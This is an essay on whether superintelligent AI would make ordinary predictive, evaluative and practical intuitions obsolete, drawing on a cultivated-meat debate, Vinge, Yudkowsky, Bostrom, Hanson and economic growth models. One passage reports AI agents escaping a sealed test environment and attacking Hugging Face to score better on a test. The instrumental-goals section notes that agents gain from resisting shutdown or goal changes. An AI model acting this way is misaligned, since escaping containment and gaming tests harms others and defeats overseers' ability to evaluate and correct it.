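# Would Advanced AI Make the Future Too Different for Ordinary Intuitions to Apply?

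## What the claim says, and three kinds of intuition it could defeat

People who write about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how much ordinary judgement would still apply in a world where machines can do everything people do. Some think such AI would change nearly every familiar feature of life, so today's intuitions would no longer be a guide. Others expect a richer, faster world that still contains people with recognisable wants, living under institutions descended from today's. The disagreement draws on economics, history and moral philosophy. It matters in practice because charities, governments and private savers already make plans that reach into the period in question. An argument among animal campaigners in 2026 made most parts of the disagreement explicit.

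### A dispute about meat

Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in steel tanks, without slaughter. It is still hard to make at scale, and many opponents of factory farming hope that AI will remove the difficulty. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good), explained why that might not be enough. It said that the science has to work, but factories must also scale, regulators must approve the product, governments must lift their bans and shoppers must choose it. By then, seven US states had made cultivated meat illegal. The post attributed the bans mainly to the farm lobby and found no obvious way for AI to reverse that pressure, which might even grow as the product improved. Purely as an illustration, it put the odds at 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing,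 50% for faster regulators, 40% for weaker political opposition and 70% for consumers. Multiplied together, these give about 11%.

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) quoted the passage about the farm lobby and argued against it. He saw no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would still matter once AI can replace human labour and judgement in every domain. He considered only two futures plausible: either AI progress slows, because it hits a wall or people choose to stop it, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. A world with revolutionary AI and today's factory farms fits neither. The post had held today's institutions fixed in order to say something useful, an acknowledged limitation, but Dickens answered that "no change" is a prediction like any other.

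If the two political steps in the illustration became certainties, the 11% would rise to about 57%. But the discontinuity argument doesn't support that number either. A commenter under the cultivated-meat post, who made the same case as Dickens and partly in the same words, said that the defensible entry for regulators, politics and consumers is that AGI makes them too difficult to predict. On that view, these steps can't be given probabilities, so the chain can't be multiplied into an overall estimate.

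The premise about the farm lobby was also weaker than either side assumed. *Meat Is Dead*, a law review article (Mortazavi 2026), traces the state bans largely to economic protectionism but also to deeper cultural anxieties. The main US cattle association has since come out against the bans (Mother Jones 2025), while the politicians who passed them spoke of global elites and social engineering. The lobby may be a small obstacle even without AGI, but hostility that never depended on farm incomes could outlast an economic upheaval that wipes those incomes out.

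### What each side means by AGI

Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. The term "transformative AI" classifies AI by its effects, and one definition is AI whose impact on society is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. That wording goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares it with three other published definitions. One of these requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and another covers anything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer the term to "human-level AI" because a system might transform society without thinking like a person or matching one in every ability.

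Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the strict sense, is AI that can do every task a human can do, including physical tasks through robots. The term has this meaning below unless an author uses a weaker one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field.

The cultivated-meat post used "AGI" to mean something less advanced, covering levels 2 to 4 on a Google DeepMind scale, which run from competent work up to the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and excluding superintelligence. With that meaning, and a long interval before anything stronger arrives, much of the post is reasonable, because excellent software wouldn't change a food regulator's basic role. Its author also conceded that most of the conclusions probably fail if superintelligence follows soon after AGI, as Dickens expects. So the two would have disagreed little about whether today's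 farm lobby would matter a few years into a world with superintelligence.

The same thing happened under another post, *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete*, whose author assumed that humans as we know them continue to exist. One commenter replied that people they talked to in AI safety mostly pictured a different future, in which even good outcomes leave some biological humans living much as the Amish do now, without being a major force. The author was surprised, and agreed that if this was the claim, animals would no longer be farmed. A third person asked whether "transformative AI" was supposed to mean the singularity, and the commenter withdrew the term.

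Some disagreement remains even with the terms defined. Dickens holds that even AI stuck at the level of a 99th-percentile human would push unemployment close to 100%, and that the political order would probably not survive this. The cultivated-meat post suggests that institutions and tastes could be slow to change: societies might insist on a human making the final decision, and shoppers might want food they know and trust whatever their income. Dickens's conclusion follows for AGI in the strict sense only if cheap AI labour leads people to stop hiring one another, and economists disagree about whether it would. For the weaker kind, the conclusion also requires AI to do physical work, since a machine that reasons like an expert can't necessarily cut hair or lay pipes. His two-way split also has critics. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes a plausible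 future in which AI brings serious dangers while remaining short of superintelligence.

### The two views at their best

The discontinuity view is that transformative AI changes so much that intuitions formed in the present world are no longer a guide. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026) explains the reasoning to relatives who were new to it. Earlier machines always left some work for people, so displaced workers could move to other jobs, but AI that does everything better than the best humans would leave no jobs to move to. Human labour has also been a bottleneck on progress so far, and such AI would add the equivalent of billions of scientists and entrepreneurs. Rosenfeld lists things that could slow this down, such as time-consuming experiments and lagging institutions, but finds it plausible that hundreds of years of progress would happen in months or years.

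Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer of AI scenarios whom Dickens quotes at length, conveys how that might feel by imagining someone in England who lives through the years 1520 to 2020 at a hundredth of normal speed, so that the five centuries seem to last five years. In the first year the state religion keeps changing, but people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth year the railway, the telegraph, Darwin's theory of evolution, electric light, the aeroplane and the First World War all arrive.

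On a careful version of the view, people learned their intuitions in a world where human labour was scarce, human officials ran the institutions, and change was usually slow enough to get used to. If AGI removes all these conditions together, the past record of those intuitions is no longer much reason to trust them. This argument doesn't require everything to change.

The continuity view says that enough of today's institutions, motives or values would remain for those intuitions to stay useful. People who hold it can still expect AI to have large effects. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts an industrial explosion followed by material abundance, and gives cultivated meat an 80% chance of being developed in such a world. It argues that the same robots and biology would make farmed meat cheaper too. A rich person who could eat farmed meat for a year for $10, or cultivated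 meat for $10.25, would buy whichever they liked better, and few people now say they would prefer cultivated meat. The paper therefore puts the chance of cultivated meat (or some other method without living animals) taking over most production at 40% once it exists, or 32% overall.

The author calls these numbers a matter of feel, and they deserve little weight. The structure of the argument is better. It rests on taste, which persists when scarcity ends, and wealth gives people more power to indulge it. The weak point is the condition that the beings making the choices are still humans much like us. The discontinuity view denies this, or at least denies that their choices would still decide what happens.

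### Predicting, judging and acting

"Intuition" is a loose word, and the claim that intuitions fail could be true of one sort and false of another.

A *predictive intuition* is a quick judgement about what is likely to happen, such as that farmers will lobby against a product that threatens to ruin them. An *evaluative intuition* is a quick judgement about how good or bad an outcome or act would be, such as that it is bad to keep a hen in a cage where she cannot spread her wings to save a few cents on eggs. A *practical intuition* is a quick judgement about what to do now, such as that a movement that expects a long fight should train more campaigners, or that a thirty-year-old should save for old age.

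The dispute about meat is almost entirely about prediction and action. Nobody in it doubts that the hen's suffering is bad, and not knowing whether anyone will farm hens in 2100 is no reason to doubt it. When Dickens urges activists to ask whether a well-behaved AI would be good for non-human animals, he relies on this evaluative intuition but rejects most of the predictive ones.

Practical intuitions can also fail because a prediction is right. In one of Dickens's examples, a charity correctly foresees that AI will keep getting better. It may feel natural to respond with workshops that teach the staff to use AI. But more capable systems take less skill to use, and once they surpass human workers, the training is useless.

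The predictive intuition can also fail while the practical one survives nearly intact. JamesÖz, a commenter on Dickens's essay, argued that if the future becomes that strange, nobody can say how advocacy today would affect it. Advocates can then make most of their difference in the worlds that stay fairly normal, so they should spend their money much as they already do. Vaintrob and West start from a similar premise in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, but they conclude more strictly that an intervention's expected value in the longer run after transformative AI should count as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to think the intervention is robust. The two views agree about a campaign that gets results in three years. They disagree about one that needs thirty, because its value then depends on how likely the normal worlds are.

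Evaluative intuitions can fail even when predictions are accurate. Someone could correctly predict that minds will run as software in thousands of identical copies and still have no reliable sense of whether deleting one copy is anything like killing a person.

### Different, unpredictable, bad

A world can be very different and still be predictable in some respects. Dickens thinks it nearly impossible to say what strategies animal advocates should follow after AGI. He compares this to predicting Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, since anyone who could do that could beat him. Yet he confidently predicts that AGI would speed up almost all kinds of work and would shape the future, either because it would control the future or because humans would rely on it for most tasks. His position is weaker than the event horizon thesis, according to which we cannot predict what follows the arrival of superintelligence.

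A world can also be unpredictable without being especially strange. Another commenter, titotal, complained that Dickens's essay assumes every technology anyone has proposed gets built soon after AGI. Someone from 1965, titotal said, might be baffled by a future with immensely powerful computers in people's pockets and no human spaceflight beyond the moon. Dickens replied that anyone who finds AI too unpredictable to plan around should also stop predicting that it will solve cultivated meat. That demand for consistency is fair, and it counts against people who forecast the half-changed world. It has less force against someone who offers that world as one scenario among several, as the cultivated-meat post's author said they were doing.

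A strange or unpredictable future is not necessarily bad. Rosenfeld says he does not know whether the outcome would be unprecedented flourishing, the death or disempowerment of everyone, or something in between. A familiar future could also be good or bad. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* suggests that factory farms, if they survive, might become far more humane because treating animals well would cost almost nothing relative to people's wealth, but it also takes seriously the possibility that they will spread through the galaxy.

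### If and when

When AGI will come and what would follow from it are separate questions, and people often hold a strong view on one and a mild view on the other. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, suggests that the long run may bring an "Unrecognizable Age", even though much of the blog argues that people overestimate AI's near-term impact. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* also says that a future dominated by AI might arrive slowly, and that the phrase even covers humans who stay in charge while gradually upgrading their own brains.

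Separating the questions also resolves some apparent conflicts. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) found that AI currently helps least with hostile policymakers and consumers, and tentatively predicted that it would not help with political bans in the next five years. This forecast explicitly assumes that neither AGI nor transformative AI arrives in that time, so it can be right without contradicting Dickens's argument, even though it resembles the position he attacks. Timing does matter for practical intuitions, and Dickens says that advocates should concentrate on traditional campaigns if AGI is a long way off.

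As of late 2026, there are reasons to take the conditional's premise seriously. At the start of April, Rosenfeld wrote that AI had not transformed the world and was not yet very useful in his own job, but he pointed to the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long software tasks take human experts and checks whether AI can complete them. The length of task that the best systems could handle doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently perhaps every four. By the autumn, *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, listed an announcement by OpenAI that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and a report by Anthropic that its own models had written 80% of its new code in May. The essay also described how hundreds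 of AI agents got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a large repository of open AI models, to try to score better on the test. The mathematical result and the coding figure are the companies' own claims, and none of this is AGI in the strict sense, which would also require robots that can do a nurse's or a plumber's work.

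## Whether a world with superintelligence can be predicted at all

The event horizon thesis goes further than Dickens. *Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry by steven0461 in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, defines it as the view that superintelligence will have alien and unpredictable results in a way that no other technology does. If that is right, predictive intuitions about farm lobbies fail, and so does any careful forecast that might replace them. People usually credit the thesis to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, but he claimed less than his readers often suppose.

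### Vinge's argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce minds greater than human ones within thirty years. They might be computers, networks that "wake up", people closely joined to machines, or people with biologically improved brains. Animals, he argued, often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. Humans can simulate solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. They would also design their own successors, on ever shorter time scales. Vinge called the transition a singularity, a point "where our old models must be discarded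 and a new reality rules".

A superintelligence's speed or its depth of thought could make the future unpredictable, and Vinge separates the two. By "weak superhumanity" he means a human-like mind that runs very fast. Such a mind would outpace us, but we know roughly what it would be like because our own minds are similar. By "strong superhumanity" he means a mind that thinks more deeply than ours. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever reach a human insight. He thinks we should study strong superhumanity if we want to know what a world with superintelligence would be like.

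He still makes predictions about that era, though. He expects minds that exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem they are working on. He also expects machines of merely human ability to survive as components of larger ones. He thinks guesses about that era can be better or worse, so he isn't claiming that prediction is impossible.

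Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't use the black-hole image either. Commenters on the *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of questions and answers about the singularity, pointed out that the essay never mentions event horizons, and that physics works at an event horizon and fails only at or near the singularity inside the black hole. In later replies to critics, Vinge said he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

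### The argument from chess

The best-known argument for the event horizon thesis is not in Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. According to the argument, you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. The argument has the following steps.

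1. Anyone who could predict a superintelligence's choice in every situation could make those choices themselves.
2. Anyone who made those choices in every situation would perform as well as the superintelligence, and so would be as intelligent as it for practical purposes.
3. No human is that intelligent.
4. So no human can predict a superintelligence's choice in every situation.

The argument is valid, and its premises are close to true. The first premise needs an exception for tools, because someone who knows little more than the rules of chess can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it on their phone. This exception weakens the argument only slightly, because the person and the phone together play at the program's level.

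The conclusion rules out only predicting every choice, so many choices may still be predictable. A beginner can often foresee that a chess champion will take an undefended queen. Results may also be predictable when individual choices are not. A spectator may have no idea what the champion will play next against a club player and still be nearly certain who will win.

Suppose the spectator thinks the champion might play any of ten moves. The chance of a win is the sum, over the possible moves *m*, of the chance of each move times the chance of winning after it:

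$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{win} \mid m)$$

If the champion would win 99% of the time after any of the ten, the champion's overall chance of winning is 99%, however the spectator spreads the probability among them. We can therefore predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, as long as all the likely ways lead to it. steven0461 applies this to AI: if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how.

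To forecast the result, the spectator has to know the champion's goal, since a champion who is letting a child win uses the same skill to produce the opposite result. The spectator also has to know that the champion is skilled enough to overcome the obstacles. The forecast fails if the opponent is another champion or the game is roulette. In chess, the spectator normally knows the goal from the rules and can judge the champion's competence from past games. The definition of superintelligence implies a good deal of competence but doesn't specify a goal.

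Competence may also have a ceiling. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes an objection by Anderson and Lawrence that the complexity of the environment limits how far anything can predict, and therefore how intelligent anything can usefully be. If they are right, the real world is in some respects more like roulette than chess. A superintelligence would miss its targets more often, and knowing its goals would help us less in predicting what happens.

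Even a spectator who knows both things can predict only the result, not which pieces will still be on the board at the end. Much of what people want to know about the future is like the question of which pieces will remain. For example, whether anyone farms hens in 2100 could be a side effect of what the most capable minds are trying to do, so we can't predict it just by being confident that they will succeed.

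### The 1998 symposium

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity, and 13 did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed for two weeks on an email list. Vinge was used to hearing that machines could never equal people, but this time the most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

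The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three things: very fast change (which he called Verticality), superintelligence, and unpredictability. He wasn't at all sure that unpredictability would hold even if the other two did, and he thought that including it in the definition had created a mental block. Some later definitions leave it out. In *The Singularity*, for example, Chalmers uses the word for a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

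The physicist Michael Nielsen, another contributor, later treated the last step as a matter of probability. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he asked how likely the world is to become "utterly unrecognizable" once machines far exceed human intelligence, and thought a reasonable person could say anything from 20% to 90%. Someone who says 20% accepts superintelligence but still sees an 80% chance of a world we would recognise. A reader objected that the major continents would presumably still be there, and Nielsen agreed that "utterly unrecognizable" was too vague.

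Strict unpredictability means that no one can know what the world will be like after superintelligence, however hard they try. Bostrom also objected that, if this were so, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we couldn't anticipate how any present action would affect the world after it. This doesn't show that the strict claim is false, because an unwelcome conclusion can still be true, but it is a problem for people who assert the claim and also warn of disaster. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* argues, in the summary by Goertzel (2015), that advanced AI poses a potentially major existential risk, which is a forecast about the world after superintelligence. A weaker claim avoids this problem. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* observes that we can expect profound changes without knowing what superintelligent beings will think of.

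### The track hypothesis

Bostrom also offered a way to make predictions. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so people should be able to influence what those minds value. The minds will have technology advanced enough to make the world fit their values. A forecaster can therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of the thing valued, and once events are on the track to one of these states they continue until they reach it. If pleasure is the winning value, the matter in colonised space ends up in whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. As in the chess inference, but on a much larger scale, the forecaster can predict the end from the goal without knowing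 the moves.

Bostrom admitted that we might know the winning value and still be unable to work out what would maximise it. For example, we might not know what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like. Even if we knew in the abstract, we might have no sense of what living there would be like. In that respect, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, though we could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

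The hypothesis has weaknesses that he treated more lightly. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. He accepted that one could in principle want to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it. Many people who now worry about AI think such mistakes are easy to make. The hypothesis also works best with a single dominant value. If several powers with different values bargain, they may reach an outcome that none of the original tracks led to. Some values, such as keeping promises or leaving a forest alone, aren't about producing more of something and have no obvious maximum. The method predicts the future from what the winners will want, which helps only if their wants are easier to predict than the future itself. Whether those wants would be human ones is a separate question.

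### Fog, walls and goldfish

The writer Damien Broderick told the symposium that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on transhumanist questions, had tried to separate three meanings of "singularity". In the *Transcension*, people become something completely different and unknowable. The *Inflexion Point* is the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow down. The *Wall*, or *Prediction Horizon*, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much because things get too weird. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because people used it to end discussions, as believers do when they invoke the will of God. Broderick added that the Wall resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance. Forecasters might be unable to see past 2050 even if the world of 2051 turns out to be fairly ordinary.

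Vinge had suggested that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson rejected the comparison, denying that every mind is baffled by much more capable ones. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no capacity for abstract thought. Humans have that capacity, along with language that can express a huge range of ideas, and groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson saw no reason why any new concepts of mind we needed couldn't be explained to us. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it does now, with no sharp cutoff.

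Even insects predict human behaviour better than the comparison suggests. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that fleas and cockroaches have thrived in human company. None of them understands us, but their instincts contain a working model of the few human habits that matter to them. We might likewise predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but it is less reassuring about intuitions. An insect's model works where people behave like the animals its ancestors survived, so a butterfly can flee a net but has no response to a farmer who ploughs up the meadow.

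Hanson also argued that ordinary economics would still apply. Smarter or faster machines make certain kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster from then on. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, and engineers had gained enormously from computers for decades without speeding up the rate at which computers improved. The philosopher Max More similarly argued that a superintelligence would need money, the cooperation of slower organisations, and time to wait for experiments. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Both arguments are about the pace of change, and they are strongest while the new minds depend on the existing economy. Vinge thought that such beings would soon build their own infrastructure.

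Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still felt that superhumans would be truly unknowable, but he called this an intuition and said he had no decisive argument against Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find Hanson's more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions based on vast amounts of unconscious processing, and would seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

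In *Singularity*, a post to the email list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the milder wording was hard to object to. Most thoughtful people would grant that almost anything might happen to our descendants over a billion years. Vinge expected this to be true within a few years of the first superhuman minds, so the dispute was about timing. Nine days later Hanson told Finney and colleagues that he gave up, because by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

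Vinge would not settle for the word "horizon" because it sounded to him too much like past technological changes, which flexible human minds had been able to absorb. He thought the coming change would probably be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. It might also break the continuity of identity, as when a four-cell embryo becomes a child. These claims about how different the world would be can be true even if much of that world is predictable.

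### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007, people were using "singularity" to refer to several theories. Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date new technologies fairly precisely |
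| Event Horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction | Only an equal mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds are better at making still smarter minds, which creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

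Yudkowsky says the core claims of the three singularity schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. Describing the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, as one school's strong claim allows, contradicts the strong claims of the other two. The word "singularity" is therefore used both by people who think we can predict the timing of future events from current trends and by people who think we can know nothing about that future.

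Each of the three core claims is a reason to distrust intuitions about the future. People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, imagine new gadgets used by the same sort of people as today, and overlook what happens when an invention improves the inventor. But someone could accept all three claims and still make forecasts. Only the strong form of the Event Horizon implies that forecasting is impossible, and the chess argument falls well short of proving it.

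Yudkowsky had once gone further, telling the 1998 symposium that our default assumptions ultimately come from evolution, the physics of everyday objects and the game theory of mortals, and that none of these would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Predicting anything about a world with superintelligence requires a premise that does survive. The most likely candidates are physical limits, competition, and the instrumental goals that many different agents share.

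### Physical limits

If nothing travels faster than light, even a superintelligence would wait at least 200 years for a reply from a colony 100 light years away, so the distant parts of any large civilisation would have to act with some independence. Nielsen gave the symposium other examples of such limits. In 1982, two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Present-day theory may therefore contain further limits that nobody has noticed. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, and even modest cases would need an impossible amount of time or space. Vinge had played with the idea that a post-singularity world could reach any measurable goal that humans can state, but he accepted that these were good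 examples of clear goals it could not reach.

An obvious objection is that physics may be incomplete. Vinge told the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that some of the barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of this kind in the 1860s, when he calculated that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years because no energy source he knew of could have kept it alight for longer. Nuclear fusion had not yet been discovered, and the sun is now known to be about 4.6 billion years old.

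Kelvin's mistake also shows which limits deserve the most trust. He relied on the conservation of energy, which still stands, and on a list of energy sources, which was incomplete. A claim that no known process can do something may stop being true when a new process is discovered. A law that physicists have tested in very different conditions is safer, because any theory that replaces it will have to give nearly the same answers in those conditions. A superintelligence might find exceptions in conditions that nobody has explored, so forecasts based on physics are slightly less than certain, but this doesn't make all possibilities equally likely.

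A more practical problem with physical limits is that they rule out some futures without showing which of the others is likely. For example, a galaxy full of factory farms and a galaxy with none are both compatible with the speed of light limit. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since people forecast those badly even in the present world.

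### Competition

Bostrom thought that if several independent agents were competing, we could predict some of their behaviour by considering what was economically rational. For instance, they would trade when both sides gained, and those that wasted resources would fall behind. We could predict this without understanding their thoughts, just as an economist who doesn't understand semiconductors can still expect chip makers to cut prices when a rival does.

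The difficulty is that we don't know whether a superintelligence would have competitors. Bostrom suspected that it might not, and Yudkowsky asked in 1998 whether there would even be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one separate agent. The answer depends largely on how fast AI improves. If one system improved itself from human level to far beyond it in a week, rivals would have no time to catch up. If progress took decades, many systems would probably advance together. In a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities.

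In the symposium, Sandberg argued that a technology gives its first owner lasting power over everyone else only if no other technology can stop it, the owner is far enough ahead to prevent rivals from developing their own, the owner can detect their attempts, and the owner is willing to use it even against desperate retaliation. The United States had nuclear weapons first and still could not control their development elsewhere. Sandberg expected AI to emerge similarly, among competing groups and early prototypes. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because AI could help design better AI, whereas nuclear weapons cannot improve their own design.

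Competition among machines also says little about people. It might preserve prices and contracts while the parties to them are no longer human.

### Instrumental goals

Some goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Writers on AI call these instrumental goals. An agent that wants to prove theorems, protect whales or make park benches will generally do better with more energy and materials, and worse if someone switches it off or rewrites its goals. This offers a way around the problem of the missing goal in the chess inference, because a forecaster who doesn't know what a superintelligence ultimately wants may still be able to predict its instrumental goals.

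Bostrom's boldest prediction in 1998 looks like a case of this. He expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers have seen no such wave from elsewhere. Bostrom rejected Vinge's suggestion that advanced civilisations are simply too weird for us to interact with, and Vinge, in his reply to the symposium, thought that civilisations destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the singularity would. There may also be nobody out there. The absence of a visible wave is only weak evidence against the prediction, but it is a reason not to treat the prediction as established.

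The inference holds for an agent with lasting aims that more resources would always serve. A system that answers questions and has no plans of its own doesn't need to gather resources, and neither does one with a modest aim that is soon satisfied. Very intelligent beings might also have no wish to dominate every part of other people's lives; Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Or they might prefer a niche that humans don't occupy, much as people and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth. In what Nielsen called a Limited AI scenario, large parts of human life would go on much as before, and people would be as predictable as they are now. This scenario is the continuity view's best case for keeping familiar intuitions in a world with superintelligence. Whether the scenario would last depends on how much the machines' projects need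 resources that people use.

### What stays predictable, and on what condition

- A superintelligence will probably achieve its aims, if we know what they are and its abilities exceed the obstacles and the opposition.
- The long-run state of the world will reflect the winning values, if one agent or a united group is in control, its values stay fixed, and those values pick out a particular end state that we can work out.
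- No one will signal faster than light or create energy from nothing, if the laws concerned also hold in conditions that physicists have never tested. Proofs that a problem is hard to compute apply only to the kinds of computer they cover.
- Trade and the pressure not to waste resources will continue, if several independent agents want the same scarce things and none can suppress the rest.
- Powerful agents will gather resources and resist interference, if they have lasting aims which that would help.
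- People and their institutions will behave in recognisable ways in any part of life that superintelligent systems leave alone, provided that people themselves have not changed too much.

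## What earlier technological revolutions changed and what they left alone

People who expect advanced AI to bring a break with the past point out that farming and then industry each made the economy grow far faster, and that another jump would fit the pattern. Those who expect continuity point out that people still married, competed for rank and obeyed officials after both revolutions. Both claims can be true, because the economy can grow faster while people keep doing these things.

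### Another jump in growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the past two million years of the world economy as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at roughly regular intervals. In his May 2000 revision, Hanson's preferred model has three modes.

| Growth mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over what came before |
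|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The first speed-up is measured against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The three factors are fairly similar. If the next mode of growth is faster than industry by one of the same factors, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by 250, 150 or 140). At the slowest of these rates, it would become between three and four times as large in a month and nearly seven million times as large in a year.

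Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That would explain why farming economies did not grow at the industrial rate. He mentions computers that substitute for most human labour as one possible source of the next mode. In the December 2000 version of the paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century (Hanson 2000).

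How abrupt a transition is depends on whether the new way of producing things replaces the old one or works alongside it. Hanson combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with this formula:

$$C(x,y,a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

A high value of *a* gives a sharp switch, and a value near zero gives a slow blend. He estimates *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers. For industry it is 0.094, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming. This is why the table has industry becoming dominant as late as 2020.

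Growth could also have sped up continuously, without distinct modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds on an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, *y*:

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B}$$

If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE. Without shocks, each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before ($2^{-0.55} \approx 0.68$). The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, so if that doubling followed this pattern, the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the 41 or so years after 2019.

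In Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, the median date of this explosion is 2047. He doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result to mean that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It could shoot upwards, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

### Guesses about ancient populations

Both models rely heavily on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who calculated world output from world population. The population figures back to 10,000 BC came from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's figures for years before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population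 from their view of how its economy was doing, so economic estimates based on those populations partly reflect what they already believed about the economy. For the nearly two million years before 10,000 BC, Hanson had just two population estimates.

The apparent acceleration in growth well before industry depends on an uncertain population estimate for AD 1. The usual figures show much faster growth between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but that comparison is sensitive to an error of a factor of 1.5 in the AD 1 figure, and the real error could easily be larger.

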